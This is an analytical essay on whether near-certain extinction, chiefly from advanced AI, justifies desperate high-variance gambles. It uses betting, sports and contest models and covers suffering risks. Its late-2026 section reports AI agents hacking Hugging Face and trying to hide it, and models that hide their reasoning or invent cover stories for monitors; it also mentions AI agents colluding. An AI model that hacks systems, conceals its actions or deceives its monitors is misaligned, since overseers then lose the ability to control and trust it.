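# Acting when extinction looks nearly certain and no solution is known: does desperation justify high-variance and unconventional measures?

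## The argument from desperation

The argument from desperation is the claim that near-certain human extinction leaves little to lose and so justifies actions that would otherwise be too risky. People reason the same way when less is at stake. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner kick. According to a much-repeated story, Frederick Smith, the founder of FedEx, took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company going for another week. Without money for fuel, the company would have failed even if it had kept the $5,000, so it seemed to have little to lose by betting.

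Some people who expect a catastrophe to kill everyone reason about humanity in the same way. Much of the current debate concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the same argument applies to an engineered pandemic or an approaching asteroid.

### Likely dangers and stubborn ones

An existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Humanity could lose that potential without dying out, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that can never be overthrown. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Survival, in this debate, therefore means coming through a particular danger.

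The argument starts from the baseline survival probability, which is the chance that humanity survives the danger if the actor does nothing unusual. For a single engineer, the baseline includes the effects of whatever governments, companies and other engineers will do, along with the engineer's own ordinary efforts. An engineer who estimates a low baseline is therefore forecasting what everyone will do, and can get it wrong as easily by misjudging other people's actions as by misjudging the danger.

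A low baseline chance of survival means that disaster is likely, but a likely disaster can still be easy to prevent. Suppose astronomers find a huge asteroid on course to hit the Earth in twenty years. Engineers know how to deflect it, but no government has funded the mission or plans to. Extinction is then close to certain, even though one budget vote would remove most of the danger. By contrast, a lethal burst of radiation from a nearby star is very unlikely in any given century, but no one could stop it. To choose well, an actor needs to know how much each available action would change the probability of survival, which cannot be learned from an estimate of the danger alone.

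### Unconventional, high-variance, irreversible

Talk of desperate measures tends to run together three properties that can occur separately.

An unconventional action falls outside normal practice or opinion. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) describes a pure example. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years because he expects AI to kill everyone before he could retire. Most financial advisers would object, but the choice has almost no effect on whether humanity survives, and he could resume contributions at any time.

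A high-variance action could turn out much better or much worse than the baseline. A research institute takes such an action when it moves half its staff onto one speculative idea for three months, since the idea may be very successful or the neglected work may suffer badly. But institutes do such things routinely and can move the staff back.

An irreversible action has bad effects that nobody can undo or correct. When an archive shreds its expired files on schedule, the action is ordinary and its result is predictable, but the archive can never get the files back.

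Distinguishing unconventional, high-variance and irreversible actions limits what desperation could justify, even if the argument worked. Someone who can show that an unconventional action is harmless doesn't need the argument from desperation to justify it. Even if a bad position calls for gambling, it takes a further argument to show that it calls for an irreversible gamble.

### The premises

The argument has four stated premises:

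1. On the present course, extinction is nearly certain.
2. No known ordinary action changes that much.
3. Extinction is about the worst outcome there is, so a failed attempt costs little.
4. Some unusual action has a wider spread of outcomes, and survival is among them.

Therefore the actor should take the unusual action.

The argument's appeal comes from an asymmetry between possible losses and gains. Suppose the baseline probability of survival, *p*, is 0.01. By premise 2, every ordinary action leaves it at about 0.01. By premise 3, all failures are about equally bad, so only the chance of survival matters. An unusual action can lower that chance by at most one percentage point, but could in principle raise it by as much as 99. If *p* were 0.5, the largest possible loss and gain would be equal.

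The case changes if any one premise is removed. Without premise 1, the gamble puts a good chance of survival at risk. Without premise 2, the sensible course is to do the ordinary thing that works. Without premise 3, some failures are worse than others, and the actor has to ask what a failed gamble would destroy that extinction alone would have left intact for a while, or whether it could bring about something worse than extinction. Premise 4 is too weak even as it stands, because the conclusion requires an action that raises the chance of survival. An action with a wide range of outcomes, survival among them, may still lower that chance.

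Three more premises usually go unstated:

5. The actor can recognise an action that fits premise 4.
6. Nobody else's choices matter.
7. No moral limit applies.

An online exchange in 2022 made premises 5 and 6 explicit. In April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a half-joking post called "Death with Dignity", which declared survival unattainable. Ladish (2022) replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* with advice from card games, where an "out" is a specific, possibly unlikely development that would let a losing player win. Ladish argued that a player who is badly behind should identify the outs and play for them. He said this did not justify crazy or violent plans, because most such plans are stupid and unlikely to work.

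Several commenters weren't reassured. One pointed out that a card player knows what outs remain, whereas nobody facing extinction does. A destructive plan can look rational to someone who assumes that no one on Earth has a better idea or ever will, and people make that assumption without noticing, by failing to ask. The same commenter thought it much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Another expected that a hundred people playing to their outs with no shared leadership would get in one another's way.

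The commenters have the stronger argument. Even if most violent plans fail, a desperate person always has a particular plan in mind that looks like the exception. As for premise 7, a plan might raise the chance of survival but require killing bystanders, and premises 1 to 6 don't settle whether anyone may do that.

### Who thinks extinction by AI is nearly certain

The clearest case is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity collectively, would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lays out the steps of its argument. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave. Training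 a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. Those goals can be strange, much as evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced but produced a species that craves ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around, and in a conflict people would fare like cavalry from 1825 against a modern army. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

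The pair have not softened their view since. In their first-anniversary post for the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting". Gioino reports that in October Soares put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50 percent.

They hold premise 2 less firmly than their reputation suggests. MIRI's statement of its position, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with the field's current understanding, but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. The prediction is therefore conditional. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone with probability 0.95, and that someone will build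 one with probability 0.6. The chance of extinction is then 0.57. Nearly all of the remaining 0.43 is the chance that nobody builds one, which is a matter for laws and treaties. So MIRI has lost hope that technical research will arrive in time, but still thinks politics could prevent extinction. Soares told his interviewer that he does not think extinction is inevitable. He recalled C. S. Lewis's remark that the atomic bomb, if it comes, should find people playing tennis, and said he would rather it found them lobbying for non-proliferation treaties.

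People can disagree about what counts as ordinary politics. Soares also said he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if the data centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence, and compared this to American strikes on Iranian uranium enrichment sites. He presented such strikes as the way a nation treats a serious problem, but many people would place them under premise 4.

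### Who rejects the premises

Near-certainty is a minority view even among people who work on the danger. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says in his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. His own estimates of extinction by AI run from one in five to one in three, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, who has been sceptical of such scenarios since a 2018 book and remains so. Over a shorter horizon, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives "maybe 20%" to the chance that within a year misaligned AI leaves a person dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage, a remark that the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

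These numbers are frightening, but they are far below what premise 1 requires. On Alexander's figures, humanity has a roughly 67 to 80 percent chance of escaping extinction by AI, and an action that went badly wrong could eliminate most of that chance. Someone can believe AI is the gravest danger in the world and still have far too much to lose for the argument from desperation to apply.

Kraus disputes the near-certainty by raising three questions that he thinks nobody can yet answer. The first is how hard alignment, the work of steering an AI's goals, will be. Evolution had no engineers who could stop it, run tests and make changes, but AI development does, and existing AI systems might help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to find the solution on its own would already be too dangerous to trust. The second question is whether a hostile superintelligence would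 win. Monitoring, tighter security and billions of other AI agents might get in its way, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to collude. The third is what will happen before anyone builds one. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could kill everyone, and without such a break, step-by-step testing remains useful. None of this shows that the danger is small, as Kraus says, but it does make an estimate of 99.5 percent hard to defend, because a figure that high requires confident answers to all three questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is more hopeful still.

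Other critics reject the framing. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else, and complains that journalists assume the people building the technology know best. This is a fair warning about whose estimates get repeated, but it bears only indirectly on whether they are right. Some estimates also come from people with no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told the BBC in September that an estimate above 10 percent was "not unreasonable".

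Someone can also think the danger is extremely close and reject premise 2 outright. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows development, and concludes that in many of the worst cases avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive slowing within six to twelve months. Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies, lobbying the state of California and, after a serious enough incident, lobbying Washington, but proposes no wild gambles. Jurkovic also complains that most fellow campaigners are working on plans too slow to matter.

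### Why the question is live in late 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide it. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that by late September, debate over the plausibility of doomsday scenarios had intensified, after several executives endorsed slowing the technology down.

In November, Madison Mills (2026) of Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Her more than two dozen sources described models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Researchers have found no technical means of controlling the most advanced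 models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous and "many" is not based on a survey, but neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even at a cost.

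The fictional AI that destroys humanity in Yudkowsky and Soares's book bears on Kraus's question about what happens before superintelligence. It can solve the Riemann hypothesis, and its makers do no real safety testing, which Kraus found implausibly careless. An Anthropic mathematician has now presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, and the companies are arguing internally about whether to release such models at all. The capability came sooner than many people expected, and amid more alarm than in the story.

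The resignation that set off the autumn's debate shows the argument from desperation at work inside the laboratories. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He did not call the safety work fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but he stayed in his job. The reasoning Coxon described resembles the argument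 from desperation: the danger is coming whatever one company does, so a careful company gives up little by joining the race. This reasoning depends heavily on a guess about what everybody else will do.

Coxon's choice was lawful and very mild for a protest. He had contacted Soares a day or two beforehand, and Soares suggested that he consider organising his co-workers instead of quitting. Soares now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored the advice. Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could start such a large row. The row also poses a problem for premise 2, because quitting a job is an ordinary action, and Soares, who has spent over a decade on the problem of extinction, did not foresee how much attention this resignation would get. Nobody can yet measure whether the attention has made survival more likely.

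## When a wider spread of outcomes raises the chance of survival

Premise 4 of the argument from desperation is that some unusual action has a wider spread of outcomes than ordinary actions do, and that its possible outcomes include survival. Whether the wider spread helps depends on what varies.

Suppose a government facing a lethal engineered pandemic has two plans. The ordinary plan gives humanity a 5 percent chance of survival. The other relies on an untested vaccine that has an even chance of working. If the vaccine works, humanity's chance of survival is 10 percent, and if it fails, zero. The vaccine plan's average is therefore also 5 percent, so the plans are equally good. If a working vaccine brought only a 9 percent chance, the vaccine plan would be worse, at 4.5 percent. When plans are described by their survival probabilities, a wider spread has no value unless it raises the average.

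The variance of the final result adds no information either. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of survival, so two plans with the same *p* have the same variance. Raising *p* also raises the variance, up to 50 percent. Funding a mission to deflect an asteroid would not normally be called a gamble, but if it raises humanity's chance of survival from 1 to 40 percent, it also raises the variance from about 0.01 to 0.24.

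Advice to seek variance makes sense when the variance is in humanity's underlying position, such as how well its defences work when they are needed, and when humanity survives only if that position crosses a threshold.

### The threshold model

Imagine that a single number measures how well prepared humanity is when the danger arrives, and that humanity survives if the number reaches a threshold *T*. Nobody knows the number in advance. The forecast is a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual measure of spread. The chance of survival is the part of the bell curve that lies above the threshold:

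*P* = Φ((*m* − *T*)/*s*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve lying below a point *z* standard deviations above its average. If the average is two standard deviations below the threshold, the chance of survival is 2.3 percent. Doubling the spread without changing the average raises the chance to 15.9 percent, because the same shortfall is now only one standard deviation. Humanity is then about seven times as likely to survive, though it is no better prepared on average. If the average is instead two standard deviations above the threshold, doubling the spread cuts the chance from 97.7 to 84.1 percent.

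Most real gambles also lower the average. The research institute that moves half its staff onto one speculative idea neglects its other work, and that work was contributing something. Suppose humanity starts 2 units short with a spread of 1, and a gamble doubles the spread to 2. The result depends on what the gamble does to the shortfall:

| Shortfall after the gamble | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
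| 2 (unchanged) | 15.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

When the average outcome is below the survival threshold, a gamble raises the chance of survival only if it multiplies the spread of outcomes by more than it multiplies the shortfall, which is the distance from the average up to the threshold. If it doubles both, the chance stays the same. Extra spread alone can't raise the chance to 50 percent, because less than half of the bell curve lies above the threshold while the average is below it. An actor who starts at 1 percent and hopes to gain anything close to 99 points therefore needs an action that improves humanity's average position.

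The same formula applies to sport, where a win by one point is as good as a win by twenty. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, replaces *m* − *T* with the difference between two teams' average scores and divides it by their combined spread. A basketball team that makes half its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages one point per shot either way, but the three-pointers have twice the variance. The underdog should therefore shoot threes and the favourite twos. If the underdog makes only 30 percent of its threes, switching to them lowers its average score by a tenth and raises the variance by 90 percent. Skinner calculates that, against an opponent that makes 55 percent of its twos, the switch improves the underdog's chance of winning once its deficit exceeds about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or roughly 8 points with 20 possessions left.

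His example from American football shows that the play with the best average gain can be the wrong choice. A team can choose a run that gains 3 yards and works 90 percent of the time, a short pass that gains 10 yards and works 25 percent of the time, or a "Hail Mary", a long throw that gains 50 yards and works 2 percent of the time. The run gains the most on average, at 2.7 yards, and the Hail Mary by far the least, at 1 yard. But if the team needs 50 yards in ten plays, even ten successful runs would leave it 20 yards short. Ten short passes would gain enough 8 percent of the time, and ten Hail Marys 18 percent.

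*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) points out that a favourite should do the reverse and accept a lower average score in return for a narrower spread. In Skinner's version, a team in the lead should prefer conceding one point for certain to an even chance of conceding two.

### The success curve

A threshold that divides certain survival from certain death is too sharp for most dangers. A well-prepared world can still be unlucky, and a badly prepared one can get away with it. A success curve is an S-shaped curve that turns the strength of humanity's position into a probability of survival, with no sudden jump. The most convenient one measures position in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. With natural logarithms and a position *x*, the curve is

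*P* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The chance of survival is 50 percent at *x* = 0 and 0.67 percent at *x* = −5. Suppose an actor at −5 can take a gamble that is equally likely to move humanity's position up or down by 2. The chance of survival would become either 4.74 percent (at −3) or 0.09 percent (at −7). These average 2.4 percent, more than three times the original chance. For an actor at +3, the same gamble would lower the chance of survival from 95.3 percent to an average of 86.2 percent, since it leads to either 99.3 percent or 73.1 percent.

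The difference comes from the shape of the curve. Below 50 percent the curve is convex, meaning it gets steeper as it rises, so a step up raises the chance of survival more than an equal step down lowers it. From −5, the step up adds about 4 percentage points and the step down subtracts just over half a point. Above 50 percent the curve flattens as it rises. From +3, the step up also adds about 4 points, but the step down subtracts 22. The slope at any position is *P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest at *P* = 0.5.

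In a bad enough position, a gamble can raise humanity's chance of survival even if it will probably fail. From −5, a gamble that moves humanity up or down by 2 breaks even if it succeeds one time in eight. From +3, it has to succeed about 84 percent of the time. Two people can therefore agree about what a proposed action would do and still disagree about whether to take it, because they have different estimates of humanity's current position. If Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI is read as a 0.5 percent chance that humanity survives, humanity is at about −5.3, and an even chance of moving up or down by 2 raises the chance of survival to 1.8 percent. Alexander's range includes a 75 percent chance of survival, and from there the same gamble cuts that chance to 62 percent.

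Research on contests finds the same dividing line. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* shows that a contestant does better with a riskier performance when fewer than half the contestants can win, and with a safer one when more than half can. When contestants can choose how much risk to take, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) find in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one, but that a moderate amount is sometimes best in between.

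From −5, a certain improvement of 1.3 in humanity's position would raise the chance of survival as much as the fair gamble of 2 either way. An actor who can find such an improvement doesn't need to gamble, and the improvement would also help from +3. The case for gambling from a low position therefore depends on premise 2, that no ordinary action changes much.

### Bold and timid play

The gambling version of the problem goes back to a 1965 book by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. *How to Gamble If You Must* (Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp, 2009) recounts it as the story of a gambler who must repay the mafia a fixed sum or be killed. She has part of the money and access to a casino. Having almost enough won't save her, so she should maximise her chance of reaching the full sum.

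Say she has $100 and needs $200, at a table that pays even money and where each bet wins 40 percent of the time. If she stakes everything at once, she succeeds 40 percent of the time. If she bets $10 at a time until she reaches $200 or runs out of money, she succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. Siegrist, in another *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the general formula. For a gambler who has *x* units, needs *a* units and bets one unit at a time, the chance of success is

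[(*q*/*p*)ˣ − 1] / [(*q*/*p*)ᵃ − 1]

where *p* is the chance of winning a bet and *q* = 1 − *p*. With $10 as the unit, *x* is 10, *a* is 20 and *q*/*p* is 1.5, which gives about 1 in 59.

The small bets do so badly because the casino keeps, on average, 20 cents of every dollar staked. The gambler who bets everything stakes $100 once and loses $20 on average. The timid gambler makes about 48 bets on average, staking about $480 in all and losing about $97, nearly everything she had. Dubins and Savage used the term "bold play" for staking all one's money each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They proved that no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target when the odds are even or worse.

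If each bet has a 60 percent chance of winning, the single large bet succeeds 60 percent of the time, while betting $10 at a time succeeds 98.3 percent of the time. A gambler with favorable odds does better by making as many bets as possible, because luck averages out.

To apply this to a danger, an actor has to ask whether the danger is growing faster than ordinary work can reduce it. Kraus thinks engineers may be able to test and correct one AI system after another. If so, they are at something like the 60 percent table, and a wild gamble would waste their advantage. If AI companies make their systems more capable faster than anyone learns to control them, each year of ordinary work resembles another small bet at the 40 percent table. Even then, a particular wild plan needn't have a 40 percent chance of working. The casino gives the gambler the same odds on large and small bets, but a government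 or research institute has no such guarantee.

Bold play is also just one of many optimal strategies at the bad table. Suppose the gambler has $500 and needs $800. Bold play tells her to bet $300. If she wins, she is safe, and if she loses, she has $200 left and must win twice in a row. Her chance of success is 49.6 percent. She could instead bet $100. If she wins, she has $600 and bets $200 of it, which either gets her to $800 or puts her back at $400. Whenever she is down to $400, she bets it all. Her chance is again exactly 49.6 percent. Siegrist shows that infinitely many strategies do equally well. In the casino the gambler has no reason to prefer one to another, but outside it she might. After losing her first $100 bet she would still have $400 rather than $200, which would be useful if a friend might lend her money. An actor who is losing may thus have a cautious first move that is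 just as good as the drastic one.

Small changes to the rules can make bold play inferior. Schweinsberg (2018) surveys the cases in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. In one, the casino limits the size of each bet. Suppose the target is $100, the limit is $30 and the gambler has $49. If she bets the full $30 and loses, she has $19, and three straight wins would take her only to $98. If she bets $29 and loses, she has $20, and three straight wins would take her to $100. When each bet is very unlikely to win, the slightly smaller bet is better. Bold play can also fail when the chance of winning a bet depends on how much money the gambler has. This is common outside casinos, since an organisation with more money and allies usually has a better chance with its next project.

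### Deadlines

A gambler with a 60 percent chance of winning each bet can still have good reason to bet everything if she is short of time. In *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) consider a gambler who starts with $100 and wants to reach $200. One-dollar bets are almost certain to succeed but take about 500 rounds on average. Betting about a tenth of her current money each round succeeds 99.99 percent of the time and takes about 45 rounds.

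They then give the gambler a loan shark who will kill her if she can't pay after a fixed number of rounds, and they find her best bets by working backwards from that deadline. With one round left and $100, she must stake it all, and her chance of survival is 60 percent. With three rounds left, her best first bet is $50, and her chance is 64.8 percent. The odds on each bet are the same as in the game without a deadline, but she no longer has time for small advantages to add up.

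A losing ice hockey team may replace its goalie with a sixth attacker, much as a soccer team may send its goalkeeper forward for a last-minute corner. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, calculated when a coach should do this, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goalies on the ice, each team has a 0.65 percent chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When the losing team pulls its goalie, its chance rises to 1.97 percent and its opponent's to 4.30 percent, so on average the move makes the score worse. But a team that is a goal down gains a lot by scoring and loses almost nothing by conceding, because a two-goal defeat is no worse than a one-goal defeat. Working backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, Asness and Brown found that a team one goal down should pull its goalie with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals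 down with 13 minutes left. The less likely ordinary play is to produce the needed goal in time, the earlier the team should pull its goalie. If goals were twice as common, a team one goal down could wait until about three minutes from the end, and if they were half as common, it should act with more than twelve minutes left.

Coaches wait much longer. The data analyst Meghan Hall found that teams pulled the goalie with an average of 1:13 left in 2013–14 and still only 1:37 left by March 2021, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*. So people sometimes gamble too little when they are losing.

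The hockey example also shows a weakness in premise 4. Pulling the goalie works because the sixth attacker triples the team's own chance of scoring. Asness and Brown found that if the sixth attacker were 60 percent less likely to produce a goal, a coach should wait until about the last minute to pull the goalie. A coach who sent the goalie off and put nobody on in his place would also widen the spread of possible scores, but only towards heavier defeats. The bell curve in the threshold model leaves out this possibility because it widens equally in both directions. A desperate actor therefore has to show that the extra spread raises the chance of survival.

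### Down by 30

An American football team is 30 points down with eight minutes left, so it needs four touchdowns. The defence will let it complete short passes, since these use up the clock. Each short pass feels like progress, but by playing that way the team might score once, or twice with luck, so it would lose even if everyone carried out the plan well. Its only chance is to try long throws and trick plays, most of which will fail.

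Coaches seldom go that far. A coach who loses by 14 after two steady touchdowns looks better than one who loses by 30 after a string of wild throws, and Skinner notes that a very embarrassing defeat can get a coach fired. Restraint may also be wise during the regular season, because the team has more games to play. An injured quarterback could ruin the season, and every later opponent will have seen the trick plays. So a team might reasonably hold back in October even if it would take these risks in a final.

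People who fear extinction from AI have used this sports analogy because nothing comes after extinction. A team may hold back for the sake of later games or see value in a respectable defeat, but neither reason applies to extinction. The analogy is a fair criticism of anyone who keeps doing work that feels productive but could not prevent the catastrophe even if it succeeded.

But even a final has many plays, and a team that throws away the ball with time for thirty more gives up most of its chances. Luck also matters less in a longer contest, because over *N* plays the gap between two teams' expected scores grows in proportion to *N*, while the spread grows only with the square root of *N*. By Skinner's formula, a basketball team that makes 50 percent of its two-point shots, playing one that makes 55 percent, has about a 41 percent chance of coming out ahead over 10 possessions each, 24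 percent over 100 and 8 percent over 400. Variance is therefore most useful to an underdog when little time remains, and over a long contest the underdog does better to raise its average score.

Skinner also points out that a play usually works less well the more often a team uses it, because the defence adjusts. Similarly, an activist group may get the country's attention with one shocking protest, but it can't count on the tenth to do the same.

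### What the models assume

Nobody can read humanity's position as directly as a hockey coach can read the score and the time left, or a gambler can count her money. An actor who mistakes a good chance of survival for a poor one will take risks that lower it.

The models also assume a known threshold. A coach knows that one more goal ties the game, but nobody knows how much safety research or international agreement would be enough. This uncertainty already provides some of the spread that a gamble would add, so the gamble helps less. In the earlier example, humanity was 2 units short with a spread of 1, and doubling the spread raised its chance of survival from 2.3 to 15.9 percent. If the threshold is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, doubling the spread raises the chance from 18.6 to 24.0 percent.

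The threshold may also move, as when the gambler's debt grows while she plays. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't always give her more reason to bet boldly. She should bet boldly at some levels of wealth, but at others a smaller bet is provably better.

Finally, the threshold model and the success curve both treat every defeat as equally bad. This is nearly true in hockey, although Asness and Brown mention one exception. The NHL's last tiebreaker for playoff places is goal difference over the whole season, so conceding a goal into an empty net can occasionally hurt a team. For humanity, some defeats would be much worse than others. A failed gamble could bring extinction forward by decades, or lead to a lasting future with so much suffering that extinction would be preferable.

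## What can still be lost, and what survival would be worth

People facing near-certain extinction still have several things that a failed gamble could destroy. This counts against premise 3 of the argument from desperation, which is that extinction is about the worst outcome there is, so a failed attempt would make things only slightly worse.

People facing near-certain extinction can still lose their remaining chance of survival. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million lives on average. A gamble that lowers that chance by half a percentage point loses 40 million lives on average, as many as a gamble that raises it by the same amount would save.

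If the catastrophe is ten years away, people now alive still have up to 80 billion years of life between them to lose. Other species may have even more to lose. An engineered pandemic that infected only humans would not harm whales or forests, but a nuclear strike on the laboratory making it might start a war that harmed them too.

People facing near-certain extinction could also lose the trust and institutions they would need to make use of good luck. If a researcher finds a working vaccine at the last moment, governments have to believe her, factories have to make it and people have to agree to take it. Lies and law-breaking can damage that trust, but so can a lawful campaign. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways a push to pause AI development could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse one later, when it would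 do more good. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave the warnings would lose credibility. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign could also help, for instance by winning money for safety research as a milder alternative.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

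Extinction at least ends human suffering. A gamble that raises the chance of lasting, extreme suffering can therefore do more harm than one that merely fails.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor define suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. A future with that much suffering could be worse than extinction, but not necessarily, since it might also contain far more happiness.

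Whether humanity survives doesn't determine how much suffering there will be. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that humans who settled space could spread suffering there, and so could a misaligned AI. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds that even an AI faithfully aligned with society's present values could make the worst faults of those values permanent. Even without AI, governments trying to stop anyone from engineering a pandemic might build a surveillance system that no later generation could overthrow.

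### Near misses

Partly succeeding at giving an AI human values may be worse than failing. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, a stock example of a goal unrelated to human ones, might kill everyone but would have no particular reason to create minds like ours. An AI that almost shared human values might fill galaxies with such minds and repeat any mistake about what makes their lives good.

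In his simplest example, engineers give an AI a perfect description of what people value and tell it to produce as much of that as possible. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake then turns a plus sign into a minus, and the AI produces as little as possible. A more accurate description makes this result worse. In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

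People make sign errors too. In 2016 Charles Delavan, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, had to advise on a fake security warning sent to the campaign's chairman. He meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that typing gibberish instead would have done no harm.

If nobody did any alignment research, the risk of a near miss would be about zero, because no AI would come close to human values. Perfect research would also bring the risk to zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so additional research could raise or lower it. A desperate, last-minute attempt to align an AI seems especially likely to end up near the peak, since the engineers would have time to get part of the way but not to check their work.

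Tomasik has no firm opinion about whether near misses are more dangerous than AIs with alien goals. An AI with roughly human values might know to avoid the worst kinds of agony, whereas one with alien goals might run simulations full of pain whenever they were useful.

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes that AI designers stay far away from any design that could easily turn into one that brings about a fate worse than death. An AI with a complete description of human values breaks this rule, because a small error could reverse its goals, and an enemy trying to extort something from it would do best to threaten the outcome people most dread.

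He considers giving the AI a decoy. Its designers could tell it that the worst thing in the world is a sheet of paper bearing a certain meaningless code, so that if its goals were reversed, it would only cover the universe in such sheets. He expects this to fail because a capable AI would see that the decoy served no purpose and leave it out of any successor it built. He prefers an AI that performs limited tasks and has no full account of human values. Its trainers could also give the same label to every outcome as bad as death or worse. Such an AI would lack the information to pick out the worst outcomes, even if its goals were reversed.

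Yudkowsky says designers can't keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its limits. But he argues that most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill people, and that doing worse would take an unusually specific goal. He therefore thinks fates worse than death are rare, while Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as likely as extinction. The two views are easier to reconcile if much of the suffering would be a by-product, as in the example of the unhappy minds. In any case, a desperate actor choosing between two equally promising gambles has reason to prefer the one whose failures end in extinction rather than something worse.

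### How much misery is a chance of survival worth?

Suppose good survival is worth 1, extinction 0 and lasting misery −*k*. If a scheme raises the probability of good survival by *s* and the probability of misery by *m*, the expected value changes by

*s* − *km*

Say a scheme adds 1 percentage point of survival and half a point of misery, both at the expense of extinction. The change is 0.01 − 0.005*k*, so the scheme is worth it only if *k* is below 2. More generally, the larger *k* is, the less extra misery it takes to cancel the benefit:

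| *k* | Added chance of misery that cancels 1 point of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points |
| 2 | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 0.1 points |
| 100 | 0.01 points |

People can find their own *k* by imagining a choice between certain extinction and a lottery between good survival and lasting misery. Their *k* is 2 if they would need at least a two-thirds chance of good survival to accept the lottery, and 99 if they would need at least a 99 percent chance. With a *k* of 99, the scheme above does as much harm as lowering the chance of good survival by 48.5 percentage points.

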